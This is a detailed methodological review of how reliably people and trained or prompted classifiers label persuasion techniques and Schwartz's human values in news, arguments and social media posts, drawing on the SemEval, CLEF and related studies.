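To develop software that detects propaganda, computer scientists have built collections of news articles in which annotators mark each passage that uses a persuasion technique, such as a slogan. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) describes an early collection with 18 techniques. In a trial, four annotators independently marked six articles. Their agreement was measured with gamma, a coefficient that allows for slightly different passage boundaries. Gamma was 0.34 for the location of passages and 0.31 when the labels also had to match. The small difference suggests that annotators had much more trouble finding the passages than naming the technique.

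*SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) used an extended version with 536 articles, 8,981 marked passages and 14 techniques for a competition. Two professional annotators marked each article separately, then met with a third person to settle doubtful cases. Gamma between each annotator and the final labels averaged 0.6. This overstates how well independent coders would agree, because the annotators helped choose the final labels.

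Da San Martino and colleagues define a slogan as a "brief and striking phrase" that may include labelling and stereotyping, and say that slogans tend to act as emotional appeals. Their example, "BUILD THE WALL!", is also a policy because it calls for a specific action. Policy was not on the annotators' list, so they only had to tell slogans apart from other techniques, such as loaded language (emotionally charged words) and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride).

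The two highest-ranked programs in the competition had F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.54 for slogans. They classified about 62% of all passages correctly, and both had an F1 of 0.77 for loaded language, the most common technique. These figures are approximate because the organizers later found a bug in their scoring software. The programs had an easier task than a coder who starts with a whole article, since they received passages already marked as propaganda and only had to name the technique. Without an F1 for slogans between two people, it is hard to say whether 0.54 is poor or close to what a second annotator would achieve.

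More recent collections include few slogans. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023), which covers posts that mix languages, has 45 slogans and 693 cases of loaded language. It also has 44 cases of "glittering generalities", a traditional name for attaching a virtue word such as "freedom" to a cause. Its two annotators agreed with an alpha of 0.76 across all the techniques, but that figure mostly reflects the common ones.

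*Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (2026) has 205 slogans among 3,922 marked passages from Indian news, and reports an average F1 of 0.63 between annotators. That average comes from 20 articles with 46 marked passages. If slogans were as common there as in the whole collection, the annotators saw two or three, far too few to show whether people can agree on what a slogan is.

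### Appeals to values

A later SemEval competition, in 2023, added a category for appeals to values. About 40 annotators labelled roughly 1,600 news articles in six languages for 23 techniques. Most had experience of similar work, and they had a 60-page guide, a training course, practice articles and regular meetings. Even so, *Holistic Inter-Annotator Agreement and Corpus Coherence Estimation* (Stefanovitch and Piskorski, 2023) reports an alpha of 0.342 for their agreement before curation. The two curators who had labelled the same articles reached 0.588.

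Stefanovitch and Piskorski also report disagreement for each technique. They looked at cases where two annotators had marked almost the same stretch of text and at least one had used a given label, then calculated how often the other had chosen a different label.

| Technique | All annotators | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to values | 19% | 13% | 67% |
| Slogans | 20% | 33% | 20% |
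| Flag-waving | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Loaded language | 4% | 5% | 9% |

Stefanovitch and Piskorski class slogans and appeals to values as fairly easy, which fits these figures. But the figures leave out every passage that only one annotator marked, so an annotator who missed half the slogans could still have a low disagreement rate on the rest. Alpha was 0.342 even though the rates for the most common techniques were so low, which suggests that many disagreements were about whether to mark a passage at all.

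Some percentages are probably also based on very few cases, so a rate of 67% could mean two out of three. Stefanovitch and Piskorski take higher disagreement among the stronger annotators as a sign that a technique needs a clearer definition. Slogans show this pattern, but a single extra disagreement might be enough to produce it.

However, the definition may be unclear. The guide's example of flag-waving is a sentence calling for America to be made great again and for tighter immigration laws. The sentence contains one of the best-known slogans in American politics, so an annotator could reasonably label it as either flag-waving or a slogan.

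The case for training is stronger with appeals to values. The guide defines them as giving weight to an idea by linking it to values that the audience sees as positive. In one example, a company says it will keep paying men more than women because that is standard practice and it has always kept to the same standards. Annotators who think unequal pay is wrong may not want to call this an appeal to values. Stefanovitch and Piskorski report that some annotators made this kind of mistake because they did not realize that their own opinion of what counts as a value was irrelevant. The stronger half of the annotators disagreed on only 13% of cases, so the distinction can probably be learned.

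Stefanovitch and Piskorski conclude that, for most techniques, most disagreements came from annotators not following the written definitions. This is plausible for appeals to values because the annotator only has to find an idea and a value offered in support of it, not judge whether the writer holds that value. If a politician who doesn't care about tradition appeals to it in a speech, the label is still correct. Good agreement on appeals to values therefore would not show that annotators can tell whether a statement expresses the speaker's own values.

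Classifiers mostly did best on the techniques that annotators found easiest. This could mean that those techniques have recognizable wording, that their labels contain fewer mistakes, or both.

Recognizing a slogan can also require knowledge from outside the text, which the guide forbids annotators to use. This rule is workable if a slogan is any short and striking phrase, but less so if it is a ready-made phrase that people repeat to show which side they are on. A reader who has never come across "Facts, not feelings" may take it for the writer's own words. Two coders who follow different news could therefore disagree about it even if both understand the instructions.

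### Values, rights and duties

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to separating values from norms. For its dataset, ValuePrism, GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on 31,000 situations, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. The dataset has about 98,000 values, 49,000 rights and 72,000 duties. Values are goods or ideals that people cherish for their own sake. Rights are claims a person has against others. Duties are obligations that hold whether or not the person wants to fulfil them, which makes them similar to norms.

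Three crowd workers checked each item in a tenth of the situations, and all three approved 91% of the items. This was a verification check, in which people judge whether a proposed label is acceptable. That is easier than blind coding, in which they choose a label without seeing anyone else's.

The workers answered one yes-or-no question about whether each item was "relevant, sensible, and reasonable". Under the instructions, relevance included fitting the definition of a value, right or duty. But a worker might have approved an item simply because it seemed sensible, and nobody had to choose between the three types, so the check mainly tested plausibility.

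The workers also said yes 97% of the time individually, and Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several coders) was 0.04. If three workers each said yes to a random 97% of items, all three would approve 91% of them, which matches the published figure. Sorensen and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the skewed answers, and they may well be right that nearly all the items were good. But the answers provide almost no evidence that the workers could have recognized a bad item, let alone one under the wrong heading.

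The wording makes the types easy to see, because the workers saw the items under the headings "Values", "Rights" and "Duties", and most duties begin with "Duty". The same concern can appear under more than one heading. Honesty is listed as a value for some situations and a duty for others, and equality is listed as both a value and a right. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person can cherish honesty and also feel obliged to be honest, but it means an item's type may depend on how GPT-4 phrased it.

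The study could have checked the types better by moving some items to the wrong heading and rewording them to match. If workers approved "protecting family" equally often as a value and as a duty, their approval would be no evidence that the types were right. Blind coding would have been even better, with workers reading GPT-4's explanation without the heading or the word "duty" and choosing the type themselves.

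Sorensen and colleagues found one sign that the types don't cover everything. They asked 613 people from varied backgrounds whether the lists were missing any perspective, and they said yes about 30% of the time on average. Many of the written answers gave no details. Others, such as "do what is correct", did not fit clearly under values, rights or duties. The researchers acknowledge this as a weakness of their framework.

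### The same words for different reasons

ValuePrism includes a "Duty to protect family", but four people who write "Protect the family" in a public consultation could each mean something different.

- Anna has copied it from a campaign leaflet to show which side she supports. For her it is a slogan.
- Ben wants his children to stop seeing violent videos, and will be satisfied once they do. He is stating a goal.
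- Carla thinks that parents ought to put their children first, whether they feel like it or not. She is stating a norm.
- David considers what his choices will mean for the people who depend on him, whether he is changing jobs or moving house, and he regards this as part of living well. He is expressing a value.

A coder who sees only the three words can't tell these four people apart. Two coders could still agree perfectly by labelling all four statements as values, but they would be right only about David.

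Defining the types by wording, as Park and Cardie largely do, would avoid the problem. "Protect the family" would be a policy because it tells someone what to do, and the coder would not need to know the speaker's reasons. This works well for an agency that wants to separate proposals from complaints. It is much less useful for learning what people care about, because Anna's and David's statements would get the same label.

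The rest of a comment sometimes gives the writer's reasons. In the eRulemaking corpus, 51% of policies and 28% of value judgements have a supporting reason or piece of evidence in the same comment. These shares are rough because agreement on the support links was low (alpha = 0.441), but they suggest that readers of public comments often judge a proposal without knowing why the writer made it. One-line comments have even less room for an explanation. Even a stated reason may not be enough to determine the type. "Protect the family, because strong families make a strong nation" could come from someone who cares about families only as a means to national strength, or from Anna's leaflet.

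Coders also need to know a person's reasons to tell ends from means. White's rule avoids this need by counting only what a writer doesn't defend, but its published reliabilities are for counts of values and don't show whether two coders would agree on the ends and means in a given sentence. The eRulemaking corpus, the propaganda collections and ValuePrism's human checks don't test that agreement either.

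### Asking for the reasons

A researcher can ask people for their reasons. Park and Cardie suggest a website that would tell people, as they write, which of their claims still need a reason. Klingefjord and colleagues go further by having a chatbot interview people.

Psychologists who study personal goals often ask people directly why they pursue them. In research on self-concordance, participants list their goals and rate how much they pursue each one out of interest or conviction, and how much out of guilt or outside pressure. These ratings involve no coder, so they don't measure whether two outsiders would sort the goals in the same way. They also don't fully separate ends from means, since a person can train for a marathon with complete conviction and still be doing it only for their health.

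Follow-up questions would probably help tell some of the four people apart. Ben might say only that he wants a filter on his children's tablets. David might describe a job he turned down. Anna is harder, because she could answer with another line from the leaflet, such as "Family comes first". A second or third question might show that she has nothing else to say about family, or that she cares about it as much as David does and just liked the leaflet's wording. In the second case, her statement would be both a slogan and an expression of a value, and a scheme that allows only one type would miss one of the two.

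Questions can also influence the answer. If an interviewer asks Ben whether protecting his family matters to him for its own sake, he will almost certainly say yes, even though he was only thinking about videos when he wrote the comment. People may also make up a respectable reason on the spot. An open question such as "What would change if this happened?" is less likely to suggest an answer, but it leaves the coder more to interpret.

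A small study could test whether asking speakers follow-up questions helps coders agree. Two coders would independently sort a few hundred statements into values, policies, rules, goals and slogans, and two others would do the same with the speakers' answers to follow-up questions in hand. Neither pair should include the interviewer, who might have decided on a type during the conversation. The annotators of the eRulemaking corpus and the propaganda collections worked only from what people had already written, so their results can't show how much such answers would improve agreement. If the second pair agreed much more often, a large part of the disagreement came from not knowing the speakers' reasons. If they agreed no more often, the coders probably had different ideas of what a value is, and asking the speakers more questions would not help.

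## Trained classifiers in the SemEval and CLEF competitions

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled texts and then labels new ones. Research groups tested classifiers for Schwartz's values in two public competitions. The competition at the SemEval workshop in 2023 used the crowd workers' arguments, and the one at the CLEF conference in 2024 used the Joint Research Centre's news articles and manifestos. The scores measure how well a classifier reproduces labels that people often disagreed about, so a low score can come from a weak classifier, inconsistent labels or both.

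### The 2023 task and its scoring

Each program received an argument's premise, its conclusion, and whether the premise supported or opposed the conclusion, then gave a yes or no for each of 20 categories. The 39 teams had 5,393 labelled arguments for training and another 1,896 for choosing settings. The main test set had 1,576 arguments. Kiesel and colleagues kept the test labels secret and put all arguments with the same conclusion in the same set, so a program couldn't score well just by recognizing a conclusion from its training data.

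Macro F1 is usually the average of the F1 scores for each category. Kiesel and colleagues instead averaged precision over the 20 categories (P), averaged recall (R), and combined the two averages:

score = 2PR / (P + R)

The official score is never lower than the usual macro F1 and can be much higher. For example, a program with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.2 for hedonism, and the reverse for tradition, has an F1 of 0.33 for each value. Its usual macro F1 is therefore also 0.33, but its official score is 0.60. The gap was small for the winner, whose 20 F1 scores average about 0.54 against an official score of 0.56, but the formula could still change a ranking. Fang, Fang and Nguyen (2023), in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, report that three of their four models beat the organizers' main baseline on religious texts by the usual formula, but none did by the official one.

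That baseline was BERT, an older language model that the organizers fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled arguments. A second baseline assigned every category to every argument.

### Twelve models and one threshold

The winning team, code-named Adam Smith, combined 12 transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The team took two pretrained models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, and trained each in two ways, to minimize prediction error or to maximize F1. It repeated this on three portions of the data (2 × 2 × 3 = 12). For each category, the program averaged the 12 models' probabilities and assigned the category if the average passed a threshold. The team used the same threshold for all 20 categories and chose it using arguments kept out of training.

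The second-placed team, John Arthur, used a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.5, so its program marked a category whenever the estimated probability was above 20%. A low threshold can raise F1 because F1 doesn't count categories correctly left unmarked, so it may be worth accepting several false alarms to find one more case of a rare value. John Arthur used a single DeBERTa model and scored 0.55, which suggests that combining 12 models added little.

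| Test set | Arguments | Winner | Best entry | BERT | Marks everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1,576 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 279 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| *The New York Times* | 80 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Teams had no training arguments from the religious text or the newspaper, so these two sets test whether a program works on unfamiliar material. The baseline that marks every value in every argument also scored lower on them, which shows that most values were rarer there. A program that recognized values equally well in these sets would therefore probably still have scored lower. The newspaper result is also imprecise, because its 80 arguments, from 12 articles about epidemics, contain very few cases of most values.

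Scores varied much more between categories than between the leading teams. On the main test set, the highest F1 of any entry was 0.87 for protecting nature and 0.80 for personal security, but only 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face and humility. No single entry reached all of these scores, and the winner's F1 was 0.22 for stimulation and 0.19 for humility.

### Sentences from news and manifestos

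*Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes the CLEF competition, in which nine teams labelled single sentences with 19 values. The sentences came from the ValuesML corpus, and about half express no value. Teams could use the original nine languages or a machine translation into English. The organizers scored the programs as in 2023, and the results below don't appear to be plain averages of the scores for each value either. For instance, the winner's 19 F1 scores average about 0.36, but its reported score is 0.39.

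| Program | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierocles of Alexandria (winner) | Original languages | 0.39 |
| Arthur Schopenhauer | Original languages | 0.35 |
| Best fine-tuned classifiers in English | English | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with value definitions | English | 0.25 |
| BERT baseline | English | 0.24 |
| Winner of the 2023 competition, not retrained | English | 0.20 |
| Random guessing | English | 0.06 |

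The winning program used a large multilingual model with a separate threshold for each value. It also read the two previous sentences and the values it had predicted for them. Working in the original languages avoided translation errors, and it may also have helped the program learn how each language's experts tended to label. A different team labelled each language, and 86% of Hebrew sentences were labelled with a value, compared with 30% of French ones. The English translation largely hides which team labelled a sentence. The competition results can't show how much of the program's lead came from learning the teams' labelling habits.

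The 2023 winner's F1 for personal security fell from 0.79 on the arguments to 0.07 on these sentences. In the crowd corpus, good health, a comfortable life and freedom from debt count as personal security, and about a third of the test arguments have that label, compared with only about 2% of the new test sentences. The program had learned how one project used the category, which helped little in predicting how the other project used it.

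Teams could also predict whether a text presented a value as attained or constrained. The best score was 0.83, against 0.52 for random guessing. This part was easier because the scoring included only values that the experts had marked, so a program didn't have to find them. The high score suggests that the experts chose between the two labels based fairly closely on the wording, though "attained" was the more common label for most values.

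### Thresholds and totals

Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso, who took part in the 2024 competition, published several studies of the English sentences in 2026. In *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), an ensemble of DeBERTa models scored 0.284 with a threshold of 0.5. Choosing a better threshold on validation data raised the score to 0.335 without changing the models, a larger gain than the 0.018 from combining several models.

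The threshold also determines how common a value appears to be. At 0.5, the ensemble found 39% fewer value mentions than the experts, while at the threshold that maximized macro F1, it found 28% more. Yeste and Rosso also tried setting each value's threshold so that the ensemble marked the value as often as the experts had in the validation data. On new sentences, its total was within 1% of the experts' total, with almost the same macro F1 (0.336). Two programs with equal scores can therefore produce quite different estimates of how often newspapers appeal to a value.

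Totals for individual groups can be wrong even when the overall total is correct. With the same matched thresholds, the totals for single languages were wrong by 16.5% on average. Correcting each language with about 58 labelled documents from that language reduced the error to about 4%. Part of that improvement may come from learning each team's labelling habits, since the experts' labels also served as the correct answers.

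### Gates, groups and the circle

About half of the sentences express no value, so it seems sensible to detect whether a sentence expresses any value before deciding which. Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, along with a step that first predicts broad groups of values, such as openness to change or conservation. The classifier could assign a value only if the earlier steps allowed it.

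Such a gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover anything that the value classifier missed. If the classifier would find 60 of 100 sentences about stimulation and the gate passes 80% of those 60, only 48 remain. In one comparison of two broad groups, the score on validation data rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when Yeste and Rosso scored only the sentences that had passed the gate, which excluded any that expressed a value but had been rejected. On the full test set, the score stayed at 0.58. Predicting the broad group first did not reliably help with the 19 values either.

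*Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) applies Schwartz's circle less strictly. After the classifier estimates a probability for each value, a second program chooses a set of labels, favouring neighbouring values and penalizing opposing ones, though strong evidence can override both tendencies. This made the label sets fit the circle better, while using a random ordering of the values did not. Macro F1 rose only from 0.293 to 0.294, partly because Yeste and Rosso accepted only settings that kept it nearly constant.

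This method also had little to correct, since only about 6% of sentences have more than one value. And the experts' labels don't always follow the circle. Tradition and conformity, for example, are neighbours but rarely occur in the same sentence. Adding conformity to a sentence about tradition would be consistent with the theory, but it would usually lower a program's score.

None of these methods beat the 2024 winner, which scored about 0.36 for all 19 values by the usual macro F1, the measure the 2026 studies use. The best score for the English translation is about 0.34 by the same measure.

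### Prompted language models

A prompted language model reads instructions and perhaps a few examples, but doesn't train on the corpus. For the GPT-4o entry, described in *Eric Fromm at Touché*, Mishra and Morren (2024) gave the model one-line definitions of the values and asked for at most one value per sentence. Its score of 0.25 was slightly above the BERT baseline and below the best fine-tuned classifiers.

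The 2026 studies found a wider gap. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares DeBERTa with prompted models of 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. The best prompted result was 0.241, compared with 0.314 for a DeBERTa model of 184 million parameters. Increasing model size didn't consistently improve results among the prompted models or between the two sizes of DeBERTa. In the study of broad groups, a 9-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with little compute scored 0.254 on the ten values concerned with self-protection, compared with 0.342 for a small ensemble of DeBERTa-based classifiers.

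This is good evidence that fine-tuned classifiers reproduce the ValuesML labels better than these prompted models do, but weaker evidence that they understand values better. DeBERTa trained on about 45,000 sentences that the same experts had labelled, so it could learn rules such as treating opposition to abortion as tradition. A model that receives only the definition of tradition can't be expected to apply such rules. When Yeste and Rosso added relevant definitions and coding advice to the prompts, all three models improved, by 0.022 to 0.025 on average, which closed only part of the gap. Randomly chosen advice gave the 12-billion-parameter model little or no benefit, so the content of the advice mattered.

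Prompting sometimes did better than fine-tuning on values with few training examples. GPT-4o scored 0.15 for humility, while the two best fine-tuned programs in 2024 scored zero. The prompted models all date from early 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how well a current leading model would do.

### Are the values too rare?

Rarity can lower F1 by leaving a classifier with few examples to learn from. It also lowers F1 when a coder is just as good at detecting a rare value as a common one. Suppose a model finds 60% of the sentences that express hedonism and wrongly marks 10% of the others. Its F1 is 0.71 if half of the sentences express hedonism, but 0.25 if only 3% do, because most of the sentences it marks are then false positives.

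Mishra and Morren ran into this problem. They first tested their prompts on subsets in which roughly half of the sentences expressed the value in question. GPT-3.5, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 0.63 on these subsets but only 0.23 on the full test set. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.70 on the subsets, but they did not run it on the full test set, so its score is weak evidence of how it would have ranked.

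Some values are much harder for classifiers to detect than others that are equally rare. The table gives the highest F1 for each value among the 2023 entries and in Yeste and Rosso's study of context. The shares of texts with each value in 2023 are approximate because they come from the F1 scores of the baseline that assigned every value to every text.

| Value | Arguments with it, 2023 | Best F1 | Sentences with it, ValuesML test set | Best F1 in English |
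|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 9% | 0.87 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| Security: societal | 25% | 0.68 | 7.9% | 0.45 |
| Tradition | 10% | 0.65 | 1.3% | 0.46 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 4% | 0.69 | 1.3% | 0.13 |
| Self-direction: action | 25% | 0.71 | 3.5% | 0.21 |
| Self-direction: thought | 9% | 0.61 | 1.2% | 0.16 |
| Stimulation | 5% | 0.39 | 2.5% | 0.29 |
| Hedonism | 1.5% | 0.39 | 0.9% | 0.34 |
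| Humility | 5% | 0.39 | 0.2% | 0.18 |

A value's frequency only partly explains how well classifiers detect it. Across all 19 values in the sentences, the rank correlation between frequency and best F1 is about 0.58. Tradition and interpersonal conformity are almost equally common, with 196 and 195 cases, yet the best F1 for tradition is more than three times as high. Nature is rarer than self-direction in action but much easier to detect.

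Vocabulary probably explains some of the rest. Sentences about protecting nature tend to mention pollution, animals or the climate, and sentences about tradition often mention religion or custom. It is harder to tell from the words whether someone is avoiding giving offence (interpersonal conformity). But that value was fairly easy to detect in the 2023 arguments, so the difficulty also depends on the texts and on how each project applied the label.

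### Is the context missing?

The experts who labelled ValuesML read whole articles, while most programs received one sentence at a time. A sentence about a minister cancelling a visit might concern public safety or the minister's public image, depending on the sentences before it.

Yeste and Rosso gave the same classifiers either the target sentence alone or the whole document around it. The whole document raised macro F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 for the smaller DeBERTa and from 0.242 to 0.280 for the larger one. The smaller model improved most on hedonism, face and tradition, by 0.09 to 0.10 each, but did not improve on self-direction in thought. Prompted models did worse with whole documents, some only slightly. The 72-billion-parameter model's score fell from 0.215 to 0.171, perhaps because it labelled values from elsewhere in the article.

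Missing context therefore explains a modest part of the low scores. The gains are also no larger than the differences between experimental setups. In the study of thresholds, a single DeBERTa model given only the target sentence scored 0.317, about the same as the best result here with a full document and coding advice.

Context explains even less of what the programs missed in 2023, such as humility, because the crowd workers also had only the short argument to read.

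### Do the labels disagree with themselves?

Fang and colleagues suggest that low agreement between coders limited the 2023 scores. The published alpha of 0.49 was for the 54 narrow values, so two of the team labelled 100 training arguments with the 20 broad categories and reached an alpha of only 0.31. If each of them marked a category in 15% of arguments, roughly the average in the test set, this corresponds to an F1 of about 0.41 between them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the winner's F1 of 0.56 was respectable.

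The leading programs also seem to have reached similar limits. The top five teams scored between 0.53 and 0.56 with different methods, and a vote among all the teams' programs did not beat the best single program. On the main test set, 44% of the labels were found by all five top programs and 74% by at least one. All five missed the remaining quarter or so, some of which may be mistakes or readings that few people would share. However, the John Arthur team's score rose from 0.53 to 0.55 after it added just 100 arguments to its training data. If that gain is real, more labeled arguments could still improve the programs.

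ValuesML's preference for one dominant value can also count an expert's label as an error. If a curator keeps only societal security for the passage about getting children to school safely, a program that also marks concern for people's welfare is scored as raising a false alarm, even though one of the experts chose that label. In Yeste and Rosso's study of totals, the 9-billion-parameter model, prompted with examples, marked 61% to 86% more values than the experts did. Such cases may explain some of the extra labels, but not all, and nobody has counted how many were defensible.

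The best way to test whether classifiers do worse on values that human coders disagree about would be to compare F1 with human agreement for each value. This isn't possible for Schwartz's list, because agreement on each value hasn't been published for either competition's corpus, but a rough comparison is possible for moral foundations. In the tweets about Black Lives Matter, coders agreed more on care than on purity, and word-based classifiers trained on the whole Twitter corpus also did better on care. However, purity was also rarer, so either disagreement or rarity could explain why the classifiers did worse on it.

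### How a program can beat agreement between two people

A classifier's score against merged labels can be higher than the agreement between two people even if the classifier is no better than either of them, because merged labels are usually more accurate than one person's. Suppose 100 of 1,000 arguments express tradition. Three workers each find 70 of these and wrongly mark 5% of the other 900, and they make their mistakes independently. Each worker marks 115 arguments. Any two workers mark about 51 of the same arguments, so the F1 between them is 0.45.

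A majority vote cancels many of the workers' individual mistakes. It marks about 85 arguments, of which 78 express tradition. A classifier with the same error rates as one worker, or a fourth worker, would share about 55 marked arguments with the vote, giving an F1 of 0.55. The gain of 0.10 comes from the more accurate reference, since the labels being scored are as unreliable as any one worker's.

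A classifier can also raise its score by learning habits that most of the workers share, such as labeling any mention of a wedding as tradition. An outsider who has read only the instructions would not know these habits and would score lower.

For the 2023 arguments, a fair human benchmark would therefore be a fourth worker's score against the same merged labels. For ValuesML, it would be the score of an expert who labels the finished texts without having helped curate them. Neither competition reported such a benchmark, so it is unclear whether a second expert would score well above the winning program's 0.39 or close to it.

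## Surveys in which many people label the same posts

Epstein and colleagues provide a human benchmark for posts on X (formerly Twitter). Typically six people rated each post, and the researchers compared each person's ratings with those of the other raters, the group's average and those of three versions of a language model. People agreed so little that the researchers stopped seeking a single correct label for each post and instead tried to predict which values each reader would see in it.

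### How the survey worked

The posts came from the feeds of 281 Americans, who installed a browser extension that copied what X showed them. The researchers removed private, incomprehensible and unsuitable posts, which left 87,446. GPT-4o then roughly rated these for each of Schwartz's 19 values, so the researchers could pick more posts with rare values. The final set has 5,211 posts, which probably express values more often than posts in an ordinary feed do.

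In a second survey, 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, for a total of 32,370 annotations. Each annotation consists of 19 ratings from 0 to 6, one for each value. Participants first practised on four invented posts, then took a qualifying test on four more. The test covered only two of the 19 values, self-direction in action and face, and each post clearly did or did not express one of them. Participants needed two right answers to pass. If the questions were yes-or-no, someone who guessed would pass about 69% of the time.

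Participants first chose whether a post emphasized outcomes for oneself or outcomes for others and for institutions, then chose a broader group of values, and finally rated single values within that group, so they did not have to consider all 19 values for every post. Values in the branches they skipped got a 0. This saves time, but one early disagreement can change many ratings. In one post, a football player thanks his fourth-grade teacher. One participant wrote that "it's important to thank those who inspire us", and another wrote, "It is about his success." If each opened only one branch, neither could rate the values that the other saw.

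A post also counted as reflecting a value if it opposed that value. Two readers could therefore both give a post a 5 for tradition but disagree about whether it supports or opposes tradition.

### Agreement on the ranking of values

For each post, Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by one person's ratings and again by another's, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

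| Comparison | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One person and GPT-4o, prompted only | 0.165 |
| Two people | 0.201 |
| One person and the average of the others | 0.260 |
| One person and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 0.294 |
| One person and the personalized model | 0.334 |

The researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, kept the 600 on which people agreed most, and fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce the average ratings. They tested the models on 1,496 other posts.

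The correlations are low partly because most ratings are 0, so a small difference can move a value past many others in the ranking. If one person gives caring a 6 and everything else a 0, and a second person gives the same ratings except for a 1 on tolerance, their correlation is only 0.73. If two people each give a 1 to a different value and 0 to the rest, their correlation is −0.06, even though they gave the other 17 values the same rating. If both rate everything 0, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, so the researchers had to leave such pairs out.

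For these reasons, Epstein and colleagues call the measure a lower bound on agreement and advise using it only for comparisons. The advice is sound, but "lower bound" is too strong. The correlation is also undefined when one person rates everything 0 and the other does not, which means they disagree about whether the post expresses any value. Leaving out these pairs makes agreement look better. It is also debatable how much 17 shared zeros should count as agreement when each person saw a single value and they chose different ones.

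Some of the correlation may not depend on the post. People rated caring and humility much higher on average than personal security, so ratings from two people who read different posts would probably still correlate positively, as Churchill's speeches from different periods did. The study does not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.201 correlation reflects agreement about what a post expresses.

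### Why a model can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Averaging alone can produce this result. If each person's ratings combine a shared view with independent individual differences, and two people's ratings correlate at *r*, then each person's ratings correlate with the shared view at √*r*. For *r* = 0.201, this is about 0.45. A model that predicted the shared view perfectly, without any information about individuals, could therefore score well above 0.201. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations averaged over posts, but the gap between 0.201 and 0.45 is large.

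By the same reasoning, the correlation between one person and the average of five others should be about 0.33, which is higher than the observed 0.260. The gap may be partly due to rounding, because the researchers rounded each average to a whole number, so a value that one reader in six rated 2 became a 0. An unrounded average might have been a harder benchmark for the models.

The fine-tuned model's 0.294 is still respectable, because the model matches people about as well as the rounded average of eight or more other readers does and costs far less. The score shows that the model learned something about how a typical participant rates posts, which may include how often people mark each value as well as how they read a given post.

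### Average errors

The study also reports mean absolute errors, the average distance in points on the 0-to-6 scale. A typical participant was 1.113 points from the average of the other raters, and the fine-tuned model was 0.763 points from the group's average. The table shows these errors for seven values. For each value, it also shows people's mean ratings for posts that GPT-4o had rated 4 or higher and for the remaining posts.

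| Value | People's mean rating, GPT-4o gave 4 or more | People's mean rating, other posts | Error, one person | Error, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 2.55 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.03 |
| Humility | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 0.97 |
| Universal concern | 2.45 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Tradition | 1.68 | 0.68 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Nature | 3.08 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Dominance | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
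| Personal security | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Nature stands out, as it did for the trained classifiers. People gave it high ratings where GPT-4o did and mostly ignored it elsewhere, and their errors were small. By contrast, humility was the only one of the 19 values for which people's ratings did not differ significantly between posts GPT-4o rated high and other posts. People also disagreed about humility as much as they did about caring.

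However, a small error can mean only that a value is rare. Personal security has the smallest error in the table, but people hardly ever saw it, so most of them answered 0 and were close to the average. Across all 19 values, the mean rating seems to have been roughly 0.8. Someone who answered 0 to everything would therefore have been about 0.8 points from the other raters, closer than the typical participant was. The fine-tuned model's error of 0.763 is similar. The rank correlations are better evidence that the model distinguishes between values, because a coder who always answers 0 has no ranking to compare.

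### Seeing one's own values in a post

Participants also reported their own values. For eight of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in posts. These were dominance, resources, achievement, self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Republicans were also more likely to see hedonism, stimulation, humility, nature and both kinds of self-direction.

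Projection is plausible, but two other causes would produce a similar pattern. Some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, so they will rate both their own values and the values they see in posts highly. In the same analysis, holding one value often predicted seeing quite different ones, which fits this explanation. The survey's branching questions may also be responsible. Seven of the eight values, all but societal security, belong to the half of Schwartz's circle that concerns outcomes for oneself. A tendency to pick that half at the first question would raise all seven ratings together.

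If people who prize achievement report more achievement in the same posts, the makeup of a panel of coders affects its totals, whatever the cause. This may have happened in the Twitter corpus, whose coders were mostly liberal.

### Predicting one reader's ratings

To personalize the labels, Epstein and colleagues first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts on all 19 values. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how people differ, and kept 25 patterns that together explained 86% of the variation. With 51 people there can be at most 50 such patterns, so they kept half the maximum. For each pattern, they turned the most typical combination of post and value into a calibration question. For example, one question is how much the post "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" reflects novelty, and another is how much it reflects pleasure.

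All 1,079 participants answered these questions after rating their 30 posts. For each value, the researchers then trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict one person's rating from that person's 25 answers and the fine-tuned model's ratings of the post. This raised the mean correlation from 0.294 to 0.334. The predictions changed most for humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed on most.

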